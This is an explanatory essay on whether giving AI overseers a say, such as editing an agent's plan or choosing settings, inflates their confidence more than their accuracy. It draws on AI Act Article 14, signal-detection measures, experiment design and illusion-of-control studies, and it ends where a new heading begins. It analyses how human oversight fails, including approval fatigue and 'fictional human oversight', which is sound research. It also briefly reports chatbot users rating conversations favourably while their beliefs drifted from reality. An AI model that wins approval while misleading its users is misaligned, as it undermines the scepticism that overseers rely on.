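# Does giving overseers a say raise their confidence more than their accuracy?

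## The question, and the kinds of say an overseer can have

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer reviews the system's output or actions, and their task includes catching its errors. Many overseers also choose settings, edit plans, correct drafts, override decisions or write the criteria for judging the output, and each of these gives them a say in the work. The question is whether having a say makes overseers more trusting, more satisfied and surer of themselves without helping them catch more errors.

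Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out in several steps using other software, to arrange a colleague's trip to Osaka and buy yen for it. The agent drafts a six-step plan. The manager moves the currency purchase ahead of the hotel booking, removes a rental car and adds a spending limit. The agent runs the edited plan and returns a summary that matches it line by line. She feels certain the summary is right because she went through the plan herself, so she approves it. But the agent has booked the hotel for the wrong week. It made the mistake when it turned the step "book hotel" into a command with dates, a stage her edits did not affect.

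In the experiment behind *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users edited an agent's step-by-step plan for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions, and the agent then turned the plan into a sequence of actions. The study scored plan quality and execution accuracy separately, since a good plan can still end in a wrong action.

Professionals also rely on plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers put considerable effort into drafting plans with the agent, and several then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, which spared them much of the work of reading code. They had sensible reasons to plan, since settling a design early avoids repairs later and small, well-defined tasks are easier to check. Planning together may well prevent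 more mistakes than it hides. Interviews cannot show whether drafting the plan jointly made anyone miss an error, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company.

### Who oversees AI, and why they have a say

In an organisation, several people often share the work of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for the model's performance declining across many patients, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to order retraining. Elsewhere the overseer is the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that chatbot companies tell users to check the answers, and that agents stop to ask their users for permission. This user wants the task finished but also has to guard against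 it going wrong. After enough permission requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

The simplest reason to give overseers a say is that someone who spots an error needs a way to act on it. Gaube and colleagues therefore count correcting an output, halting a process and escalating a decision as parts of oversight.

Giving people a say can also serve a different aim, which is to win their acceptance. Lee and colleagues (2019) built an interface for dividing goods among people that combined explanations of the algorithm with control over its outcome. Their stated goal in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* was for people to see such algorithms as fair and adopt them. A say can fully achieve that goal even if it reveals no errors.

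Organisations also want someone to be accountable for what happens. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions caused the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. In its experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. So having a choice can go along with feeling more knowledgeable, whether or not the person actually knows more.

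### What the law requires, and Green's objection

The remaining reason is legal. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems during use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

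Overriding and stopping the system give an overseer a say, while the other items concern what the overseer knows and pays attention to. The article does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. The item on automation bias is especially weak because it covers only the overseer's awareness of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes this requirement as hard to enforce, and criticizes the Act for focusing on the companies that supply AI systems when a system's design and the setting in which it is used also cause the bias.

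Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two starting dates. The first is 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The second is 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same starting dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

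In 2022, Ben Green challenged the premise of such rules. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can do the job. He argued that the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argued that a rule relying on ineffective oversight does harm, because it legitimizes faulty and controversial algorithms and gives those who adopt them a false sense of security.

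One reply is that Green's evidence counts more against bad arrangements than against oversight itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that are necessary and jointly sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Having a say gives an overseer causal power. The office manager had plenty of that and no doubt meant well, but she lacked epistemic access to the dates that the agent sent to the hotel.

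Gaube and colleagues concede to Green that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability. They would judge an oversight arrangement by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and a signed form doesn't show that. They also warn of an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the power to prevent harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls much the same thing "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to exercise independent judgement. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic because they hold that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs, but they propose remedies, including deliberate points of friction in the software and rotating overseers.

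These replies narrow Green's conclusion but do not refute his evidence. They are conceptual works that describe what good oversight would need, and they do not measure overseers who have it. The false security Green describes also differs from an overseer's overconfidence. An agency may feel safe because somebody signed off, even if that person had serious doubts. Experiments on individuals are needed to find out whether having a say makes overseers too confident.

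### Four kinds of say

Two of the terms come from research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use algorithms even when they perform better than people. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, from process control, a say in how the tool is developed. An overseer of an AI agent seldom helps develop it but often configures it, so the definition of process control needs to be broadened to include a say in settings, inputs and plans.

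| Kind of say | What the overseer does | Example from AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Process control | Shapes how the system produces its output | A developer lists the files that a coding agent must never delete |
| Outcome control | Approves, edits or overrides the finished output | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report before it reaches the patient's file |
| Corrective feedback | Marks or fixes errors so that the system should do better later | A moderator relabels posts that a filter misjudged, and the developer retrains the filter on the new labels |
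| Placebo say | Takes a step that feels like a say but has no effect on the output | A reviewer sets a "strictness" slider that the software ignores |

One action can belong to two of these kinds. A reviewer who rewrites a wrong sentence exercises outcome control, and if the developer also trains the model on the rewrite, the same act is corrective feedback. The rewrite improves that sentence at once, but it gives the reviewer no reason to be more confident in the model's next answer until the model has learned from it.

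A placebo say is mainly an experimenter's tool. It leaves the output unchanged, so better output can't explain a rise in confidence. But a placebo say can also arise by accident. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Another found that giving an agent new directions mid-task did not get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it and start again. An instruction that the agent ignores is a placebo for that run, and the person who wrote it may not find out.

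Results for one kind of say do not carry over to another. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng tested two forms of process control in experiments with online workers. Letting people choose the algorithm used in training reduced their aversion to the resulting tool, but letting them change its inputs did not. Combining process control with outcome control reduced aversion no more than either did alone.

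### Confidence, trust and satisfaction

In everyday speech the office manager is "happy with" the booking, and that phrase runs together at least four states of mind.

An overseer's confidence in the output is how likely she thinks the booking is to be right. Her confidence in her own review is how likely she thinks her judgement of the booking is to be correct, whether she judged it right or wrong. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a reviewer who finds three mistakes in a draft may become less confident in the draft but more confident in her review.

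Trust is her attitude to the system, and it extends beyond the current booking to the next one. Researchers measure it by questionnaire or by how far people rely on the system, and these measures can disagree. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed usually had to trust the model when it used a library that the developer did not know. This developer relied on the model for lack of an alternative, and a questionnaire might record considerable unease. Another developer had some confidence in the output despite admitting to being no judge of Go, the programming language it was written in. After using Go for about a month, this developer had reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines looked legitimate, and shipped it.

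Satisfaction is whether the overseer liked the process or its result. It doesn't require her to judge whether the result is correct, so she can enjoy working with a tool that she wouldn't trust to manage her bank account.

Studies do not always measure all of these. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) lists perceived accuracy and trust separately in its title. If a study reports only one, its result should not be taken as a measure of the others.

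### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version, the satisfaction claim, is that having a say makes overseers like the work or its result more. The inflation claim is that having a say raises their confidence more than their accuracy; inflation is the difference between the two increases. The no-gain claim is that having a say raises their confidence while error detection, the share of actual errors they catch, stays flat or falls.

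An invented example shows how the last two claims differ. Suppose that reviewers without a say judge 80 of 100 outputs correctly and are on average 80 per cent confident, while reviewers with a say judge 84 correctly and are 95 per cent confident. The inflation claim holds, because confidence rises by 15 points and accuracy by only 4. If the four extra correct judgements are errors that the reviewers would otherwise have missed, the no-gain claim is false. If all four are good outputs that they would otherwise have rejected, the reviewers catch no more errors than before, so the no-gain claim is true even though their accuracy rose.

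Evidence for the satisfaction claim doesn't settle either of the other two. A study can measure whether people enjoyed adjusting an algorithm, or would use it again, without planting any errors for them to find. Greater willingness to use an algorithm may even be an improvement if the algorithm is better than the person. Satisfaction also isn't a reliable sign of worse review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to intend to do the job properly.

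There is still some reason for suspicion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which users rated conversations favourably although their beliefs, values or actions had become less well aligned with reality. They conclude that interactions that people find helpful or satisfying can still weaken the scepticism that oversight requires. People can therefore be satisfied without judging soundly, but the researchers did not compare users who had a say with users who had none, so their findings don't show that having a say causes this. A test of the inflation claim needs that comparison and must measure both confidence and accuracy. A test of the no-gain claim needs a count of the errors caught and missed.

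Psychologists have described three mechanisms that could produce the stronger effects. One is the illusion of control, in which people who make a choice overestimate how much it affects the result. People also tend to overvalue work they helped make, so they may judge a plan more favorably after editing it. Finally, people who were able to give their view often find a procedure fairer and accept its result more readily, even when their view did not affect the result.

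## Measuring confidence against accuracy

To test whether any of these mechanisms misleads overseers, researchers have to compare how confident people are with how often they are right. This is difficult because a reviewer can become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors, and confidence can rise for good or bad reasons.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and flags the ones she thinks are wrong. With no say in the work, she flags 10 of the errors and 18 correct outputs. She then chooses the system's settings for another batch of 200, again with 20 errors, and flags 9 of the errors and 9 correct outputs.

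Psychologists score such tasks with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish two kinds of thing and how readily they report one of them. Flagging an error counts as a hit, and flagging a correct output counts as a false alarm. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas, which use a function called z. It converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(90%) is 1.28.

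| Measure | Formula | Without a say | With a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (error detection) | hits ÷ all errors | 10/20 = 50% | 9/20 = 45% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all correct outputs | 18/180 = 10% | 9/180 = 5% |
| Overall accuracy | right judgements ÷ all judgements | 172/200 = 86% | 180/200 = 90% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| Criterion, c | −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] | 0.64 | 0.89 |

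Signal detection theory assumes that every output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Errors seem more suspicious on average than correct outputs, but the two ranges overlap, so she has to set a threshold and flag whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and a reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell errors from correct outputs. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a positive value means she is reluctant to flag outputs.

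When the reviewer had a say, she became better at telling errors from correct outputs but also more reluctant to object. She caught fewer errors overall because her reluctance outweighed her better judgement. If her criterion had stayed at 0.64, then with a d′ of 1.52 she would have caught about 11 of the 20 errors and raised 14 or 15 false alarms.

Her accuracy rose anyway because correct outputs outnumber errors nine to one. She avoided nine false alarms and missed one more error, a net gain of eight right judgements in 200. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when errors are rare. A colleague who approved the whole batch unread would also be right 90 per cent of the time while catching no errors. The reviewer's change was for the worse if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

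Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty, and this finding has led to remedies that would not work if the cause were a declining ability to detect faults. Radiologists classified the same X-ray differently partly because they had different thresholds for calling it abnormal. They later learned to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

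Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that the same analysis suits people who oversee AI, whether they are checking for inaccurate outputs or unfair ones. To apply it to unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because that choice determines which outputs count as errors.

The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for errors and for correct outputs. To check this, the researcher has to collect graded ratings rather than yes-or-no flags. If the assumption fails, d′ can change when only the reviewer's threshold has moved, so a modest rise like the one from 1.28 to 1.52 may not be a real improvement. d′ also cannot be calculated when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite. A common correction is to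 add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total numbers of errors and correct outputs, so that 20 errors caught out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

Values of d′ from different papers are also hard to compare. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which the person's initial decision differed from the AI's, and a reviewer may do better or worse on those than on a full batch. It also treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but reversing the labels in this way would only flip the sign of c and leave d′ unchanged.

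### Calibration and inflation

A reviewer is well calibrated if 80 per cent of the judgements she makes with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The simplest summary is her average confidence minus the share of her judgements that are right. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. However, the result can be zero even when she is badly calibrated. Suppose she claims 100 per cent confidence in half her judgements and 60 per cent in the other half, but is right 80 per cent of the time in each. Her overconfidence in the first half then cancels out her underconfidence in the second.

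Inflation compares two conditions:

inflation = (confidence with a say − confidence without) − (accuracy with a say − accuracy without)

Suppose that giving a reviewer a say raises her average confidence in her judgements from 80 to 92 per cent and her accuracy from 86 to 90 per cent. Inflation is the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy, here 12 − 4 = 8 points. She goes from 6 points underconfident to 2 points overconfident, so her confidence is inflated but closer to her accuracy than before. Had her confidence risen from 86 to 98 per cent instead, inflation would again be 8 points, but she would have gone from matching her accuracy on average to being 8 points overconfident. A study should therefore report the starting levels of confidence and accuracy along with the inflation.

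Higher confidence is warranted when the judgements it concerns have become more likely to be right, or when people were too doubtful before. In the example, the reviewer approved 172 outputs without a say, of which 162 (94.2 per cent) were correct. With a say, she approved 182, of which 171 (94.0 per cent) were correct, so she has no reason to be surer of an output she has approved. Her objections did become more reliable, since half of the outputs she flagged were wrong, up from 36 per cent. An experimenter would find this difference by asking for her confidence after every judgement, but would miss it by asking only for overall confidence at the end. The difference matters because errors get through when she approves wrong outputs.

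Having a say can also give an overseer good reason to be more confident before she checks any outputs. If her settings reduce the number of wrong outputs from 20 in 200 to 10 in 200, she should raise her confidence in an unchecked output from 90 to 95 per cent, even if she is no better at spotting the remaining errors.

Asking people whether they trust the system cannot replace these measurements. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people do this. A person may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, and both may be making the same mistakes.

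Many of the behavioural measures also have gaps. How often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, shows how much they rely on it but not whether they should. Ten of the 22 experiments used a finer measure, the share of cases in which people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. Nine measured how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Both measures require an initial answer, and most of the experiments asked people to decide before they saw the advice. An overseer who receives a finished report usually has no earlier answer, so hit and false-alarm rates fit her case better. Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers have under-explored people's ability to manipulate, contest or change the AI's assistance, which are ways an overseer could have a say.

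### Confidence can outrun accuracy without a say

People often grow more confident just by learning more, so a rise in confidence after someone has had a say does not show that having a say caused it. In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp had clinical psychologists and students read a real patient's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and stated how confident they were. Their average confidence rose from 33 per cent after the first part to 53 per cent after the last, while their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent. Guessing would have yielded 20 per cent. By the end, more than nine in ten were overconfident.

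In Oskamp's study, confidence rose about 18 points more than accuracy among people who had no influence on the case or on what they read. The study had no comparison group that answered four times without new material, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. Both explanations could apply to an overseer who edits a plan, because she also reads it closely and returns to it several times. She might have become just as confident by reading the plan without editing it.

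An experiment with AI advice found a similar split. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could revise their answer at each stage and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

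| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved the students' accuracy by almost 13 points and left their confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence, with little change in accuracy. On puzzles the AI had got wrong, they were right about 34 per cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

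In this experiment, confidence rose by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, while accuracy was measured as a percentage, so the gap between them cannot be calculated in percentage points. Every student saw the explanation last, and a third look at the puzzle might have raised confidence by itself. The researchers did not run a power analysis to calculate how large a sample they needed, and they advise caution about the findings of no difference.

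Explanations do not always have this effect. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who read a language model's explanations were right 72.5 per cent of the time, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors, against 27.5 per cent for the other group. The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, though the two experiments also used different models.

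*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's own confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An interface that gives overseers a say will often show them more text as well, so an experiment has to separate the effect of having a say from the effect of seeing more text.

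### The experiment the claim needs

A fair test needs four groups of reviewers, assigned at random, who all check outputs containing errors that the researchers planted. The first group has no say. The second has a placebo say, such as a slider that the software ignores, and reviews the same outputs as the first. The third has a real say, so its choices change the outputs. The fourth group consists of yoked controls. Each is paired with a member of the third group and reviews exactly the outputs that the partner's choices produced, but makes no choices.

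| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Placebo say against no say | The effect of seeming to take part, with the same outputs |
| Real say against yoked control | The effect of having made the choices oneself, with the same outputs |
| Yoked control against no say | The effect of the changed outputs on people who made no choices |
| Real say against no say | The total effect of having a say |

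Without yoked controls, researchers cannot tell whether having a say affected reviewers' confidence directly or only by changing the outputs they reviewed. Suppose the 8 points of inflation in the earlier example are the difference between the group with a real say and the group without one. Suppose also that the yoked controls are right 90 per cent of the time and 83 per cent confident. Their outputs made them 4 points more accurate and 3 points more confident than the group without a say, so the outputs caused no inflation. The real-say group is as accurate as the yoked controls but 9 points more confident, so making the choices inflated confidence. If the yoked controls were instead 92 per cent confident, making the choices would have added nothing, and all the inflation would have come from outputs that looked more convincing than they were. Taking the settings away from reviewers would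 help in the first case and do little in the second.

Unlike yoking, a placebo group separates the act of choosing settings from the knowledge that a real choice provides. Someone who has really chosen the settings knows what she asked for and may use that knowledge to spot an output that departs from it. A placebo step gives her no such knowledge, at least about how the system works. If it still raises confidence, the cause must be the sense of influence or the extra time and attention involved in taking the step. To separate these, the group without a say could spend the same time on a neutral task. The researchers also need to ask participants afterwards whether they believed the slider worked, because the placebo can't test the effect of feeling influential if they didn't.

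Planting errors is straightforward when all groups see the same outputs. It is harder when reviewers have a real say, because their choice of settings may prevent some errors or cause new ones. Researchers can insert a fixed set of errors after the choices take effect, and separately count the errors that the choices removed or added. They can then distinguish a reviewer who catches more errors from one who has fewer to catch.

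Another difficulty is that the real-say group gets outputs made to its own taste, while the yoked controls get outputs made to someone else's. This is a serious problem for measuring satisfaction, because people may prefer what they chose. It matters less for measuring error detection if the planted errors are factual, like a wrong date or sum.

No published experiment on reviewing AI output appears to combine all four groups, but other studies have used sham controls and yoking separately. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) distinguishes experiments that compare a sham system with a baseline from those that compare it with a working system, and mentions one in which sham controls for a social media feed increased feelings of control and trust. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) provides a model for yoking.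 Some participants in its maze research followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the exact path an earlier participant had taken. They made the same moves without having to plan them, so the researchers could separate the effects of planning from those of carrying out the plan.

An experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closest to the full design. People played a cooperative game with an AI partner. Some could choose whether to encourage or discourage certain behaviours in the partner, some had settings fixed at random, and some had settings hidden from them. Those with control judged the partner more predictable and more effective. The analysis adjusted statistically for the settings, which partly substitutes for yoking. But the participants played alongside the AI rather than checking its output, so the result concerns their opinion of the partner, not their ability to catch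 its errors.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The no-gain claim is that giving overseers a say either doesn't change how well they detect errors or makes them worse at it. Researchers often support such claims by reporting that a difference was not statistically significant, which means only that chance could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. Small studies usually produce this result whether or not a real difference exists.

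How large a study must be depends on its power, the probability that it will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. Suppose a say raises error detection from 50 to 55 per cent, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of noticing at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The standard approximation for the number of error trials in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

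Only the wrong outputs count towards this total. If each reviewer sees 20 errors and the trials are independent, each group needs about 78 reviewers. Trials are seldom independent, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful throughout. Even a correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's trials multiplies the number needed by 2.9, to roughly 230 reviewers per group and more than 900 across the four groups. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants. Planting more errors would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but reviewers who see an error in every other output may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

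In a further experiment from the puzzle research by Cohen and colleagues, 20 students in each condition saw four wrong AI answers each, for a total of 80 error trials per condition. Students who read the model's explanations corrected 16 per cent of the errors, while students who saw the probabilities that the AI assigned to the possible answers corrected 37.5 per cent. The overall test across conditions fell just short of significance (p = .055). With only 80 error trials per condition, the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference between these two rates is real, so the non-significant result could conceal a large effect.

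The same problem affects Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. AI recommendations made participants more likely to report a theme, but accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between conditions. These results are good evidence that the criterion shifted, but weaker evidence that performance was "identical", as the paper states. Benk and Miller also conclude that people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept thresholds similar to those of people with no AI help. The estimated difference was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.03. That interval includes −0.19, the shift they reported as significant for plain recommendations.

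Tests of the inflation claim should calculate each reviewer's confidence minus their accuracy and compare that gap directly between reviewers who had a say and those who didn't. Finding a significant increase in confidence but no significant increase in accuracy doesn't establish that confidence rose more, since the accuracy measure may just have been noisier.

To show that detection stayed the same, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, say 5 percentage points. If the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points, they can rule out a gain or loss of 5 points or more. Suppose overseers detect 50 per cent of errors without a say and 49 per cent with one. With 200 independent error trials per group, the interval runs from about −9 to +7 points, so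 the researchers can conclude neither that the rates differ nor that they are equivalent. With 2,000 per group, it runs from about −3.6 to +1.6 points, and they can call the rates equivalent.

An equivalence test with 80 per cent power and a margin of 5 points needs about 1,710 independent error trials per group if the true difference is zero and detection is near 50 per cent. Testing the no-gain claim takes about 1,240 trials per group, because the claim still holds if detection falls, so the researchers need to rule out only a gain of 5 points or more.

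## Illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as rating one's own chance of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". For an overseer, success means a correct output. Suppose an overseer's choice of settings makes an output 92 per cent likely to be correct, but having chosen the settings herself makes her 95 per cent sure that it is. The extra 3 percentage points could be an illusion of control.

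### Langer's lottery tickets

In Langer's best-known experiment, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces. Some buyers picked their ticket and others took the one they were given, but every ticket had the same chance of winning. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had picked theirs asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96.

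Langer thought that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when the two look alike. Choosing moves, knowing the material and putting in time help in a game of skill, so a lottery that offers choice, familiarity or involvement feels more winnable. Competition can have the same effect. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe how she tested involvement by revealing people's three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once. On the day of the draw, she let them swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept their ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The gradual group was also more confident that their original ticket would win.

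An overseer who edits an AI agent's plan encounters several of these cues at once, because she makes choices, knows the task and spends time on it.

But a high asking price doesn't show that people thought their ticket was more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons write in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021) that people may simply have liked the ticket they picked, since the tickets in Langer's studies carried football players, letters or symbols. People may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it then won. The finding has also been hard to replicate. In a 1995 article quoted in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and colleagues reported four experiments that tried to replicate the effect of choice, and all four failed.

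### Does choosing raise expectations?

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. Participants typically either chose an option or received one at random, and in most experiments all the options were equally good.

| Task | Measure | Chose | Received at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with three numbers out of six | Felt likelihood of winning (1 to 9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
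| The same lottery | Confidence of winning (1 to 7) | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Lottery with one number out of six | Bet, out of 50 cents | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Identical-looking chocolates | Predicted satisfaction (1 to 9) | 6.03 | 5.94 |
| Lottery numbers with equal odds | Bet, out of 50 cents | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Lottery numbers with different, known odds | Bet, out of 50 cents | $0.25 | $0.20 |

Choosing made no significant difference in any of the first nine experiments, whether people chose before or after the computer drew the winning number, and whether or not they could work out the odds. In the two largest of these experiments, with about 800 people each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude any increase above about 0.16 standard deviations, so a substantial effect is unlikely. The bets were sensitive enough to register real control, since people who could choose bet more when the numbers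 had chances of winning that ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

Four further experiments did find an effect. Participants either chose or were given one of several identical-looking boxes, one of which held a dollar, and estimated the chance that theirs held it. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6 per cent among people who chose their box and 32.1 per cent among those given one. A minority of participants produced this difference, since 76 to 85 per cent in each experiment estimated the chance correctly.

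Klusowski and colleagues argue that choosing lets people act on beliefs they already hold, which would explain the effect without an illusion of control. Suppose a quarter of participants think the middle box has a 50 per cent chance and the other two have 25 per cent each, while everyone else rates all three equally. If participants can choose, everyone who favours the middle box takes it, and the average estimate for one's own box is 37.5 per cent. If the experimenter assigns boxes at random, those participants get the middle box only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3 per cent. The averages differ by about 4 points, even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs about the boxes.

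To test this explanation, the last two experiments asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. The researchers then compared each person's highest estimate for any box. If choosing created an illusion, this figure should have been largest among people who had just chosen. In the final experiment it averaged 38.0 per cent before people had a box, 37.3 per cent after they chose one and 40.6 per cent after they received one at random. Between a quarter and a third of participants gave the boxes unequal odds before any selection, even though they had been told the odds were equal.

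In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people and counted how many gave unequal odds. The share was 22.0 per cent after choosing a box, 22.2 per cent after receiving one at random and 20.7 per cent before either. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured "no effect of choosing" over "some effect" by 50 to 1 in the comparison with random boxes, and by 22 to 1 in the comparison with estimates made beforehand. Superstition predicted unequal odds much better than choosing did. People who agreed more with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny" were more likely to give unequal odds, which fits the idea that the beliefs came before the choice. However, a count of unequal odds misses anyone who already favoured a box and became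 surer of it after choosing it.

By contrast, Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The deployment of personal luck*, found that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and rate their chances of winning higher. But unless a study also measures beliefs before the choice, a difference like this could reflect hunches people already had.

The newer experiments, by Klusowski and colleagues and by Monson and colleagues, tested only choice, in tasks that take a few minutes. They did not test familiarity or prolonged involvement, and someone who spends an hour editing a plan with an agent gets much more of both than someone who clicks on a box.

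### When money is at stake

Economists have mostly found little or no illusion of control. *Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2015) describes an investment experiment by Charness and Gneezy in which players bet on the roll of a die. When rolling the die themselves was free, 68 per cent of players preferred to do so, but only 9 per cent did when it cost 5 per cent of their money. Players who wanted control invested no more than those who didn't. In a similar experiment by Li, fewer than 5 per cent of players thought that control would improve their odds, even among those who chose it, and some paid to avoid picking the numbers. So people can want control without believing that it helps them win. An overseer might likewise enjoy adjusting the settings and still have a realistic idea of what the settings do.

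Filippin and Crosetto's own experiment involved 331 people in Jena, Germany. Each saw a grid of 100 boxes, one of which contained a bomb, and earned 10 euro cents for every box collected. If the bomb was in one of the collected boxes, the player lost all the earnings. In the basic version, a computer collected one box per second until the player stopped it, and an experimenter then rolled dice to place the bomb. Other players rolled the dice themselves, some after getting used to the dice, and another group clicked to collect each box.

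None of these changes made players bolder. They collected 49 boxes on average in the basic version and between 47 and 50 in the others. They put their chance of winning at about 52 per cent in the basic version and 51 per cent in the others. Filippin and Crosetto conclude that real money removes the illusion that psychologists find. Their experiment can't establish this, because everyone in it played for real money. Klusowski and colleagues also found no effect on ratings that carried no reward for accuracy, so money can't fully explain why the illusion was absent.

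### Frequent success can look like control

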